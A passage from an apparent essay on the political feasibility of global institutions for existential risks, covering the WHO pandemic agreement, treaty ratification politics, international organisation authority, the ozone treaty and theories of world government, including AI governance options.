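People can support a policy but rarely think about it. For *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, a later study, Fabre (2025) surveyed 12,000 people in 11 rich countries. Among those who weren't indifferent, majorities in every country supported almost all the global policies he tested. But when he first asked respondents what was on their minds, they mostly mentioned the cost of living and rarely global inequality. They also underestimated support for the Global Climate Scheme in their own country, typically by 16 percentage points.

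A politician has to consider how many votes an issue will change. Suppose 60 voters out of 100 favour a global body and 40 oppose it. If 1 in 20 supporters and 1 in 4 opponents would switch parties over it, a leader who backed the body would gain 3 votes and lose 10. Fabre's results give some reason to doubt that opponents feel that much more strongly. In his survey, 36 per cent of people said they would be more likely to vote for a party that joined a worldwide movement for climate action, taxes on millionaires and help for poor countries, and 17 per cent said they would be less likely. However, the party was hypothetical, and nobody was campaigning against it.

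Even a leader who wants an agreement must get it approved at home. The American political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described this as a two-level game in which a leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, parties and interest groups at another. He called the agreements that would win approval at home a country's "win-set". Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

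The rules for approving treaties affect the size of the win-set. Suppose each of the 100 US senators has a different limit on how many foreign inspections a year the country should accept, from 0 to 99. A treaty allowing 40 inspections a year would get 60 votes. That would be enough under majority rule, but the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 voted, a treaty would need 67 votes and could allow at most 33 inspections. If a rival insisted on 40, there would be no deal, even though 60 senators would have accepted those terms.

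In 2012 the US Senate rejected a treaty on the rights of disabled people that was modelled partly on American law. Senators voted 61 to 38 in favour, five votes short of the required two-thirds. Some opponents had warned that the treaty would let the UN interfere with parents who taught their children at home. Every state has two senators, so senators from the 17 smallest states, with about 7 per cent of the population, could in theory block any treaty.

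A president who lacks the votes for a treaty can sometimes win them with concessions. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) finds that presidents with a dovish reputation can win approval for arms control if well-informed legislators endorse it, but that they have to offer something in return. To get the New START treaty through the Senate in 2010, President Obama promised more than $80 billion over ten years for the country's nuclear weapons complex. A president can also join an agreement without the Senate's approval, as Obama did with the Paris Agreement, but the next president can leave it just as easily.

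A small win-set can help a government too. Putnam noted that a negotiator can win concessions by pointing to a difficult legislature at home. The United States did this in Paris in 2015, when the other governments accepted a weaker word so that the agreement would not need a Senate vote. But if several countries use this tactic, there may be no agreement that all of them can approve.

Putnam's model takes voters' wishes as given, but parties can change them. The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks built a theory of European integration on this idea in 2009. For decades, they argued, most Europeans paid little attention to integration, and governments and business groups settled it among themselves. In the 1990s it began to affect currencies, borders and citizenship, and parties started to fight elections and referendums over it. In their theory, national identity turns people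 against outside authority only when parties, mostly on the radical right, persuade voters with an exclusively national identity that the authority threatens their community. Governments then have much less room to compromise.

French and Dutch voters' rejection of a European constitution in 2005 and Britain's vote to leave the EU in 2016 both fit this account. The EU has far more power than any global body, but the World Health Organization, a weak institution, has faced the same kind of opposition. This suggests that the theory is not limited to institutions that actually overrule governments.

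### The pandemic agreement and the clause about lockdowns

WHO's members began negotiating a pandemic agreement after the failures of the Covid-19 response. Opponents in several countries soon claimed it would override national law and let WHO impose lockdowns and vaccinations. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the claim false in 2023 and said no country would cede any sovereignty.

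The fear had some basis in a parallel negotiation over the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. In 2022 some governments proposed deleting the word "non-binding" from the definition of WHO's recommendations. Gript, an Irish news site, reported that later drafts omitted disputed provisions after criticism from member states and lawyers.

Governments then wrote a denial into the pandemic agreement itself. Article 22 states that nothing in it gives WHO's staff "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. It lists what they may not require, including travel bans, vaccine mandates and lockdowns. Other articles in the text that WHO's members adopted protect governments further:

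- Spending commitments depend on national law and available resources.
- The body that reviews how countries carry out the agreement must be "non-punitive", and its recommendations do not bind anyone.
- Disputes go to arbitration only if the governments involved agree in writing.
- Three-quarters of the members voting can adopt an amendment, but it applies only to countries that accept it.
- A country can leave after two years, with a year's notice.

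These terms give the agreement little authority over states, about as much as the climate convention has. In Bostrom's pandemic case, a global body would have to overrule a government whose laws left everyone in danger, and Article 22 rules out that power.

On 19 May 2025, Slovakia forced a committee vote on the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement. Its prime minister, a sceptic of Covid-19 vaccines, had demanded the challenge, according to Le Poidevin's *World Health Organization members vote in favour of global pandemic agreement* (2025). The agreement passed by 124 votes to none, with eleven abstentions. *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement* (Medicines Law & Policy, 2025) lists the abstaining countries as Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. The full assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the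 next day. The United States was absent because President Trump had ordered American negotiators to withdraw in January.

The vote on the pandemic agreement was a success for WHO, but governments had already removed most of what a national legislature might object to. The public might have accepted more. Ghassim and Pauli surveyed ten countries in 2021, not including the United States, and found that 72 per cent of people supported a democratic world government with power over issues like the pandemic.

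### The American rejection

A treaty normally binds only countries that ratify it, but a change to the WHO's health regulations binds every member that does not reject it by a deadline. In June 2024, members agreed by consensus on a set of amendments that created a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". Governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject them.

This procedure avoids long waits for ratification, but opponents can reasonably complain that it lets a government accept new international duties by doing nothing. Senator Ron Johnson had since 2022 promoted a bill to require Senate approval for a WHO pandemic treaty, and the House of Representatives passed it in 2024. If it became law, 34 senators could keep the United States out of the treaty.

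The American government rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) claimed in a press release, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), that the amendments would let WHO order "global lockdowns, travel restrictions, or any other measures it sees fit". This was false, because the regulations still define WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, were more careful in their formal statement, which HHS published the same day. They did not mention lockdowns, and argued that the amendments expanded WHO's role, used vague terms, gave WHO undue influence over American policy and failed to deal with political pressure from China.

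Some of these points are arguable. A non-binding recommendation can still pressure a government, particularly if the domestic opposition takes it up. But both documents also presented the issue as a matter of national identity, much as Hooghe and Marks would expect. Kennedy and Rubio wanted the American people to decide health policy, "not unelected global actors". In the press release, Congressman Tom Tiffany objected to "unelected globalists", and Johnson warned that WHO's plans could lead to school closures and vaccine mandates. Two months earlier, governments had adopted the clause ruling out vaccine mandates.

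Article 22 evidently did not reassure these critics. Some may never have read it, and others may expect WHO to gain power regardless of the text. A politician who wins votes by opposing WHO has little reason to mention it. Article 22 may have helped more in countries where leaders wanted the agreement and needed an answer to their critics.

Italy also rejected the amendments, according to the Italian news agency 9Colonne. They came into force for most other members in September 2025. The United States had started the process in January 2022, when the Biden administration proposed changes to speed up the reporting of outbreaks. Its later refusal had more to do with a change of government than with a change in what the country stood to gain from early warning of disease.

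The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after Trump gave notice. Kennedy and Rubio criticized WHO for its conduct during the Covid-19 pandemic and for an agenda "driven by nations hostile to American interests". According to HHS, they also complained that WHO said it had not approved the withdrawal and that WHO claimed the United States owed it compensation. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress had reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed for that year.

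Voters had not clearly asked for the United States to leave WHO. In April 2024, about six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center that their country benefited from membership, though Republicans were much less likely to think so than Democrats. Trump had tried to leave during his first term, so his 2024 voters could have expected another attempt, but probably few chose him for that reason. A president whose own voters distrust an institution can leave it even when most of the country wants to stay, if that majority cares more about other issues.

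### Ratification still to come

Nobody could sign the pandemic agreement in late 2026, because its annex on sharing pathogens and benefits was still unfinished. After the November talks, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

Once members adopt the annex, the agreement will need 60 ratifications, so supporters will have to win Putnam's domestic game in dozens of countries. Many parliaments will probably approve it easily, because the government has a majority and the text demands little. But each year of delay brings elections that may replace supportive governments. *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026) reports a warning about the effects of delay that one of the agreement's original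 architects gave in September 2026. Opposition also extends beyond the United States, as Slovakia and Italy both abstained in 2025. If 60 countries do ratify, the agreement will bind only them, and a virus could still emerge in any other country.

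## How much authority states have handed over, and when they take it back

Governments removed almost every power from the pandemic agreement before they adopted it, but they have accepted more international authority in other areas. A majority of states can outvote the rest on civil aviation and the postal service, and dozens of European governments have agreed to obey an international court when it rules that one of their laws violates human rights.

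### Measuring authority

Hooghe and Marks lead a team that scores the authority of 76 international organisations from 1950 onwards. *From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) explains the method. The team looks at six kinds of decision: admitting members, suspending them, changing the founding treaty, setting the budget, dealing with members that don't pay, and making policy. An organisation gets two scores between 0 and 1, each an average over the six.

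The delegation score depends on how far the people who propose decisions, make them and settle disputes are independent of governments. The pooling score starts from the voting rule, with 0.33 for consensus, 0.66 for a large majority and 1 for a simple majority. The researchers multiply that number by 0.25 if the decision binds nobody, or by 0.5 if it binds only the states that ratify it. A forum that passes recommendations by simple majority therefore gets 0.25 for policy, less than the 0.33 for a body that makes binding decisions by consensus.

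The averages for the 51 organisations that existed throughout 1975–2010 hardly moved until the mid-1980s and then rose.

| | 1975 | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Pooling | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Even the 2010 figures are low. A pooling score of 0.35 is roughly what an organisation would get if it set its budget by a large majority and decided everything else by consensus. Independent staff often draft proposals, but governments almost always keep the final decision. States give up the least control over suspending members and changing the founding treaty. Organisations that pool a lot have usually done so from the start, which suggests that a weak global body would not necessarily grow into a strong one.

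Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, compared 72 organisations and found that those with more members pooled more authority, while those that dealt with more subjects pooled less. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if states pooled most with neighbours who share their values. An organisation with a single task typically does without unanimity in three or four of six kinds of decision, whereas one that covers 20 subjects typically does so in only one. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, has a powerful secretariat and court but decides almost everything by consensus. The organisations that pool most include the UN's agencies for aviation, shipping and culture, and the IAEA.

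Hooghe and Marks explain this as a trade-off between the deadlock a veto can cause and the protection it gives a government. In an organization with 190 members, a unanimity rule would let any one of them block every decision. When the organization's remit is broad, a government cannot foresee which decisions will anger its voters, so it keeps its veto.

*A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) distinguishes general-purpose bodies from task-specific ones. General-purpose bodies such as the EU have open-ended treaties and can take on problems that nobody foresaw. Their members have to trust one another's intentions, so these bodies tend to be small groups of countries with a shared identity. A task-specific body can admit every country because its treaty sets out fairly exactly what it may do.

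This suggests that states might accept a worldwide body with a single task, since states with little in common already accept majority votes in such bodies. They would be less likely to accept one with authority over existential risks in general. Nobody can list those risks in advance, so its treaty would have to be open-ended, and an open-ended treaty needs a sense of community that the world's population mostly lacks. A narrow treaty on AI might run into the same difficulty, because the technology changes so quickly.

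The scores also measure formal rules, not how states use them or how much is at stake. The shipping agency is in the top tenth for pooling, yet its members put off a vote on carbon charges in 2025 and avoided one in 2026. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where rich countries have more votes, have the highest pooling scores. States give up a veto more easily when they expect the decisions to bind somebody else, and Hooghe and Marks point out that a loan decision mainly affects the borrower, not the governments that vote for it.

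### Why a government binds itself

Human rights courts are harder to explain, because their rulings apply to the governments that set them up. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), Moravcsik examined the 1949–50 negotiations over the European Convention on Human Rights. Governments had to decide whether every member must accept a court's authority and whether individuals could bring cases against their own state, both of which the court needed to be effective.

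| | Wanted both to be compulsory | Opposed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies since before 1920 | Belgium | Britain, Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden |
| Newer democracies | Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, West Germany | None |
| Unstable or undemocratic states | None | Greece, Turkey |

Moravcsik argues that governments weighed the sovereignty they would lose to an international human rights court against the protection it offered from their own successors. Britain did not lead the campaign for such a court, as we would expect if powerful states imposed them on weak ones, and neither did the Scandinavians, as we would expect if committed democrats spread them by persuasion. Italian and German democrats had recently seen dictators come to power by largely constitutional means, and wanted to lock in democracy before that could happen again. The French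 delegate Pierre-Henri Teitgen asked whether fascism would have triumphed in Italy if an international court had tried the murder of the socialist politician Giacomo Matteotti. Sweden had little to fear from its successors, so a court would only have reduced its sovereignty. Dictators also had no reason to accept that loss, since they had no democracy to protect.

The negotiators compromised by making both provisions optional, and every member later accepted them. The pattern in the table is striking, but it comes from 15 governments and one treaty. Across more countries and treaties, the influence of other states seems to explain such commitments better than lock-in does.

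Lock-in can also work for weapons. Argentina and Brazil, which had both left military rule in the 1980s, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants. But the same argument suggests that a global body would have trouble recruiting the strongest states, which it needs. The United States is an old democracy, and China and Russia are not democracies, so all three belong to the groups that resisted the European court. An American president who feared what a successor might do with AI would have a reason to accept outside control, but ratifying a treaty would also take the votes of 67 senators who shared that fear.

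### Europe, the ozone layer and the Security Council

The states of western Europe have pooled more authority than any others, but their attempt to pool their armies failed. In 1950 France proposed a European army so that West Germans could help defend the continent without a national army of their own. Six governments signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in 1952, the same year they put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified the treaty, but the French National Assembly rejected it in August 1954 on a procedural vote of 319 to 264.

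By then Stalin was dead and the Korean War was over, so the danger seemed less urgent. Many deputies also disliked giving up control of the French army while Britain kept its own. West Germany joined NATO the following year, with national forces under allied command. The six countries returned to economic cooperation and founded the common market in 1957. Almost seventy years later the EU still has no army, which counts against the hope that cooperation on trade leads naturally to cooperation on defence. The episode also shows that states may refuse a strong institution when a looser one will protect them.

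Governments accepted majority voting slowly, even on economic matters. President de Gaulle brought the European Community to a standstill in 1965 because, as Hooghe and Marks describe, he feared that the other members would outvote France on farm subsidies. Two decades later, Margaret Thatcher's officials studied what Britain might lose from more majority voting. They expected trouble over social policy and the environment, but concluded that giving up Britain's veto was better than letting other countries veto the single market.

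The Montreal Protocol of 1987 comes closest to what a body for a single global risk would need. It first required countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. Members can tighten the limits on any gas the treaty already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes most of the developing members and most of the others. The new limit then binds every member without ratification. In 1990 governments used this rule to require a complete phase-out in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They have always agreed without a vote, though the possibility of one presumably weakened the position of any government that wanted to hold out.

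The treaty also banned trade in these gases with countries that stayed outside. Rich members pay into a fund that covers poorer members' extra costs. Every UN member has now joined, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying substances that the treaty controls.

An AI treaty with a similar rule could lower its limit on computing power as algorithms improved. But the ozone treaty had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. A small number of companies made most of the gases, and they could sell substitutes. The United States expected to gain far more from preventing skin cancer than it would spend, even if it acted alone, and no government thought CFCs would decide a war. Mistakes were also survivable. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese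 authorities cracked down, emissions fell, and the ozone layer will recover slightly later than it would have.

The UN Security Council has more formal power than either of these institutions, but its founders would grant that power only with a veto. When smaller countries objected to the veto at the founding conference in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and say they had torn up the Charter, and he ripped up a copy to make the point. Any permanent member can also block the veto's removal, because amendments to the Charter need ratification by all five.

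The Council can still do useful work where those five agree. In 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. A treaty would have taken years to ratify and bound only the countries that joined it. Several governments complained that 15 states were legislating for the whole world. But the order has no penalties of its own, and support for such measures can disappear. Russia had voted for sanctions on North Korea's nuclear programme, but in 2024, when it was using North Korean weapons in Ukraine, it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

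The strongest states thus had a reason to accept each of these arrangements. France and Germany gained a market and a lasting peace with each other, the United States gained protection from ultraviolet light at low cost, and the five permanent members gained power over other states while exempting themselves from it. If a global body could stop a great power from building a weapon, the only benefit to that power would be that its rivals were restrained too, and that benefit would be worth having only if the inspections worked.

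### Leaving, and what happens to the organisation

A state that hands over authority can usually take it back. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that governments withdrew from formal international organisations 387 times between 1914 and 2022, or three to four times a year. The number did not rise in recent years, even though there were many more organisations to leave. About nine in ten threats to withdraw did not lead to withdrawal, and about half of the countries that left later rejoined.

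Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining tool. A government uses it when it no longer wants what other members want and ordinary diplomacy has failed. Countries that are losing power are more likely to leave, because their bargaining position will be worse later. In 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, won better terms on the cost of delivering parcels from China, and stayed.

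Researchers have found no consistent link between withdrawal from international organisations and either nationalism or an organisation's authority. But states that object to a strong organisation may never join it, and withdrawal figures leave those states out. The finding therefore doesn't show that a powerful global body would keep its members as easily as a weak one.

The data also end before the latest American departures. In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation to which the United States belonged (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). On 7 January 2026 he announced that the country would leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN. The list included the 1992 climate convention but not the IAEA. Most of the entries were not independent organisations with their own member states. The United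 States belongs to about 90 such organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only a handful of them on the list, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization and a study group on lead and zinc. The United States was also leaving WHO that month, and it is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, for the third time on 31 December 2026.

Half of the states that leave international organisations later return, and the history of UNESCO shows why. The United States left in the 1980s, rejoined in 2003, left again in 2018 and rejoined in 2023, partly because it did not want China to set standards in its absence. An organisation for science and culture can survive such gaps, but a state that leaves a body that controls weapons may acquire them before it returns. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its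 supreme interests. North Korea, the only country to have announced its withdrawal, used this clause in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Of the 561 international organisations that states created between 1815 and 2005, 218 no longer existed by 2015. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and many ended during wars or other political upheavals. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that withdrawals generally cause an organisation to end, although losing a founding member raises the risk.

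Worldwide organisations have survived better than regional ones, and organisations with broad purposes better than those with narrow ones. Security organisations cease to exist more often than average, and states tend not to replace them. A worldwide body to control one kind of weapon would therefore be helped by its global scope but hindered by its narrow remit and its focus on security. The narrow remit makes states willing to join, but it may also leave the organisation with nothing else to offer them when they disagree over its only task.

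### One institution or many

Governments have mostly responded to each global problem with several institutions instead of one. Political scientists call this a regime complex, a loose set of overlapping treaties and bodies with no single authority over them. Robert Keohane and David Victor argued for this arrangement in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), after the Copenhagen climate talks failed.

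Keohane and Victor argued that states want different things from climate policy and are unsure what others will do, so trying to cover everything in one treaty leads to deadlock. Separate agreements on forests, technology, trade or particular gases can each have the members and rules that suit them. If one fails, the others continue, and governments can change one without reopening the rest. Keohane and Victor did not think every set of separate agreements would work, because institutions may contradict one another and countries may turn to whichever is most lenient.

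The ozone treaty later provided good evidence for their argument. Many CFC substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do little harm to the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to cut HFCs, which scientists estimated could avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100. Because these gases were new to the treaty, the change needed ratification. The U.S. Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with the support of American manufacturers that had developed replacements. No general climate treaty with binding limits has come close to that level of support in the Senate.

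*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, draws on the history of trade, environmental and arms control institutions to examine whether a central body should govern AI. Such a body would have more political weight than scattered ones and could stop governments and companies from choosing the easiest forum. It would also be cheaper to take part in, which matters to a small country that cannot send experts to a dozen meetings.

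But a central body may be slow to create and hard to change, which is a serious fault when the technology changes faster than states can negotiate. It must also choose between strict rules that few states accept and weak rules that nearly all accept. Cihon and his co-authors thought that one well-designed institution could be better than many, but that getting stuck with a bad one could be worse than having none. They expected fragmentation to continue for now, and advised watching whether the separate bodies began to work together or proved inadequate.

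Six years later there are many more bodies, including the UN's scientific panel and annual dialogue, China's organisation in Shanghai, the Paris declaration and the planned channel between Washington and Beijing. Each does something the others don't, so there is some division of labour. But none of them can stop a company or a government from building a dangerous system, and China and the United States rarely accept the same body. By the test Cihon and his co-authors proposed, these arrangements are so far inadequate for the most serious risks.

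### Where one gap is enough

Whether a patchwork can work depends largely on how much damage a single country outside it could do.

| Danger | What one country outside could do | What might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Very little | One capable country, with the consent of others |
| Climate change | Add its own emissions | Overlapping agreements that cover the large emitters |
| Nuclear war | Start one, if it has the weapons | Agreements among the nuclear powers, and a treaty that keeps their number small |
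| Engineered pandemic | Let one virus escape or fall into the wrong hands | Controls in every country with capable laboratories |
| Advanced AI | Build a system that nobody can control, if it has the chips | For now, a deal among the few countries that make the chips and the leading models |

In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, and it didn't need a treaty to do so. A climate agreement is still worth having even if it covers only some states. An agreement on nuclear arsenals needs only a few members, but a global body would find those states the hardest to overrule. If they reached a good agreement among themselves, a universal institution would add little to it.

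Engineered pandemics are the strongest case for rules without gaps. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. An association of such companies estimated that its members had about 80 per cent of the world's capacity, so someone who wanted the virus could look for a seller outside the association.

A patchwork of controls could still prevent most accidents without covering every country. Suppose ten countries have no controls and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophic accident. The chance of at least one accident in ten years is about 63 per cent. If nine of them adopt controls that work perfectly, it falls to about 10 per cent. The patchwork would do much less against a terrorist, who could move to the one country without controls.

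A few states could control the danger from advanced AI now, but controlling it may later require nearly all states. A deal between the United States, China and the handful of countries that supply the chip industry would cover almost every company able to train the most capable models. As the computing power needed for a given ability falls, more countries and companies will be able to build systems that only the leaders can build now. An agreement among a few states could give them time, but they would have to use that time to bring in the others or find a defence that works without them.

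## What theories of international relations say about feasibility

Agreements among a few states might gain time, but scholars of international relations disagree about whether anything stronger could follow. Realists argue that independent states will not accept a common authority over their security. Alexander Wendt argues that they are bound to form one eventually, while Daniel Deudney proposes a union in which states restrain one another without a government above them.

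### The realist argument

Realists explain world politics by the absence of any authority above states that could protect them. Without that protection, each government has to keep its own means of defence. It could safely disarm only under an authority strong enough to protect it. But no authority could become that strong until the most powerful states had disarmed, so each government waits for the others to disarm first.

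In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the American theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that states could become less secure by trying to create an authority above them. To protect great powers from one another, that authority would have to be stronger than any of them. The stronger it became, the more each power would want to control it and fear that a rival would. They would arm for that contest in advance, so Waltz called the prospect of world government "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". *The Universal Republic* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2024) describes a similar warning from the French lawyer Pierre Dubois. Around 1306, Dubois argued that any move towards a single world ruler would cause endless wars and rebellions, because the population was too large and the distances too great for anyone to suppress them.

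The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1942) criticised idealists who wanted a single world government but neglected the problem of power. He later argued that a government cannot create the community it governs. Most people obey the law because they already feel bound to their fellow citizens, and the police only have to deal with the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he feared that a world government without such a community would have to be authoritarian.

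Hans Morgenthau, the best-known realist of the same generation, thought that permanent peace required a world state and that existing conditions made one impossible. He asked whether Americans would let a world government decide how many Russians, Chinese and Indians could settle in their country each year. He also rejected the American Constitution as a precedent, because the thirteen colonies already shared a language, a legal tradition and a history under one ruler.

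Later realists often cite Niebuhr and Morgenthau as opponents of world government, but the political theorist William Scheuerman thinks this misreads them. His *Hans Morgenthau* presents Morgenthau as a strong critic of the state system who defended the idea of a world state. Niebuhr also thought a global federation desirable in the long run. Both men believed that the world community such a government would need, though missing, could grow, and Morgenthau hoped that international agencies doing practical work would help it grow. Waltz's obstacle is much harder to remove, because fear of a rival's weapons does not depend on how people feel about foreigners.

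History supports the realists' main point, that states will not consent to a world government. In 1977 the scholar Hedley Bull saw no sign that they would do so before the end of the century, and none did. But realists would go too far if they claimed that states can never accept outside checks on their security. Argentina and Brazil, for instance, let a joint agency inspect their nuclear plants.

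Realists also argue that there is no way to create a democratic world authority. They say that conquest by one state would produce an empire, and that a voluntary union against a common enemy would exclude that enemy and so would not be global. Koenig-Archibugi (2011), in *Is global democracy possible?*, replies that political units have often merged or split for reasons other than conquest or a common enemy. The European empires broke up partly because colonial rule lost its legitimacy. Of 121 cases of national independence between 1816 and 1980, only 23 involved fighting between local and imperial forces. European governments also gave substantial power to an elected European Parliament, largely because they worried that their union was undemocratic.

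These examples refute the claim that only fear and conquest move authority from one level to another, but they provide little evidence about disarmament. The end of the empires created dozens of new states with their own armies, and western European governments built their union under American military protection after the French parliament rejected a common army. No great power has yet given its weapons to a common authority.

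### Wendt's inevitable world state

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, accepts that states have no common protector but argues that this condition will eventually end itself. He guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years. National forces could carry out its decisions, much as they do in NATO, so it would not need a single army, nor would it need a single leader. A completed European Union that covered the whole world would qualify.

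Half of the argument concerns weapons. Thomas Hobbes thought that individuals need a government because even a weak person can kill a strong one. States could manage without one because they were much harder to destroy. Nuclear missiles have removed most of that difference. Wendt adds that states keep developing more destructive weapons because a state that falls behind its rivals risks defeat. As war does more damage, states have more to gain from a common authority that could prevent it.

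Wendt does not think weapons alone would unite the world. Nuclear powers can deter one another, so they may prefer a stand-off to giving up sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. Even if every state would be safer under a common government, none can trust the others enough to submit first.

The other half of the argument comes from G. W. F. Hegel's idea of a struggle for recognition. People want others to accept them as equals with rights, and some will risk their lives for it. A master can force a slave to show respect, but this doesn't satisfy the master, because he doesn't think the slave's opinion counts. The slave also has a reason to rebel. Wendt concludes that only mutual recognition is stable, and that groups that recognise each other gradually come to see themselves as parts of a larger group. He divides the process into five stages.

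| Stage | What states accept | Why Wendt thinks it cannot last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing; any state may conquer another | Equal rivals exhaust each other, and conquered peoples rebel |
| Society of states | Each other's right to exist, though limited wars continue | Wars become more costly, and people do not want to die in them |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of every dispute | Nobody has to help the victim if one state turns aggressive |
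| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | A member can still leave, rearm and attack |
| World state | A common authority that can enforce everyone's rights | He expects it to last |

The great powers are the hardest to win over, because they can already ignore demands from weaker countries. Wendt expects this to change as destructive weapons spread and smaller states join forces, until great powers find it safer to live under enforceable law than to defend their privileges. He gave North Korea as an example of a weak state that could threaten strong ones. North Korea has since acquired nuclear weapons, but the United States and its allies responded with sanctions, missile defences and closer military ties rather than offering it equality under a common authority.

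The political scientist Vaughn Shannon made the best-known criticism of Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. Wendt helped found constructivism, the school which holds that states' interests depend partly on how they see themselves and one another, and he had argued that states could make a world without government either hostile or friendly. Shannon's *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005) objects that if people have such choices, history can go backwards as well as forwards, so a world state is possible but not inevitable. Wendt replied that thinking about where history is heading makes people more aware of how their own actions help or hinder it.

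Shannon's argument is stronger. Wendt allows for any number of reversals as long as progress eventually resumes, so no war or broken treaty could count against his theory. He also assumes that humanity survives long enough for a world state to form, but the weapons he expects to push states together could destroy them first. If the chance of a catastrophe that permanently ended civilisation were 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of one within 150 years, the middle of Wendt's range, would be about 53 per cent.

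### Deudney's union of mutual restraint

Wendt took much of his argument about weapons from Deudney, an American political theorist. Deudney compared states in the nuclear age to eggs because an attacker can easily break their shells. But he does not conclude that they need a world state, and he now regards one as impractical.

Deudney's theory belongs to a republican tradition whose thinkers fear unchecked power of any kind. People are exposed to violence from other states when there is no common authority, and from their own rulers when they live under a powerful government. He therefore wants states to accept binding mutual restraints, an arrangement he calls "negarchy" to distinguish it from both anarchy and hierarchy.

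His main historical model is the United States before the Civil War. The central government was stronger than that of a loose confederation, but it had no monopoly of force because the member states kept their own militias and many citizens were armed. In a nuclear version, countries might keep small arsenals and store warheads far from their missiles. Each country's inspectors could then raise the alarm if another country began to assemble its weapons. No world authority would own nuclear weapons, so nobody could get them by seizing central control.

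This is a good answer to Waltz's warning about civil war, since it leaves much less to fight over. It would also require states to give up less sovereignty than a world state would. But governments would still have to admit inspectors, and no higher authority could stop a country that decided to rearm. The American model shows the same weakness. Its member states had far more in common than today's nuclear powers do, yet they fought a civil war over slavery that killed more than 600,000 people, and the central government emerged from it much stronger.

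### Whether the world lacks something democracy needs

Some sceptics accept that a world authority could exist but deny that it could be democratic. The American political scientist Robert Dahl argued that a citizen's chance to influence a world government would shrink almost to nothing. Others think that democracy needs a common culture, a reasonably rich population or limited inequality, none of which the world has.

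In 2011, Koenig-Archibugi tested these claims by using other researchers' comparisons of countries to check whether any country had become a democracy without the supposed requirement. If even one had, the condition might be helpful but could not be necessary.

| Proposed requirement | Evidence from within states |
|---|---|
| Cultural unity | In 166 countries, ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity had no significant effect on democracy |
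| Wealth | Between 1950 and 1990, democracies emerged at almost every income level, but poor ones were less likely to survive |
| Economic equality | Namibia, Lesotho and Botswana had the highest measured inequality but counted as free |
| Small population | Between 1960 and 2000, larger countries did better on three of four measures of democracy |
| A state | Democracy needs some central power, though perhaps not a complete monopoly of force |

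Koenig-Archibugi uses India to answer the possible objection that a country might manage without one of these conditions but not without several at once. When he wrote, India had held competitive elections for decades, even though it had nearly 1.2 billion people and 114 languages by the census's count, and about a third of the population had recently been living on less than a dollar a day.

At independence, India inherited an army, courts and a civil service from British rule, whereas the world has no central state to build on. In 1948 the Indian government used its army to take over the princely state of Hyderabad. Independence also came with the partition of British India, in which hundreds of thousands of people died after Hindu and Muslim leaders failed to agree on how to share a single state. India is therefore strong evidence that a diverse and poor population can sustain a democracy,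 but much weaker evidence that separate armed states would agree to create one.

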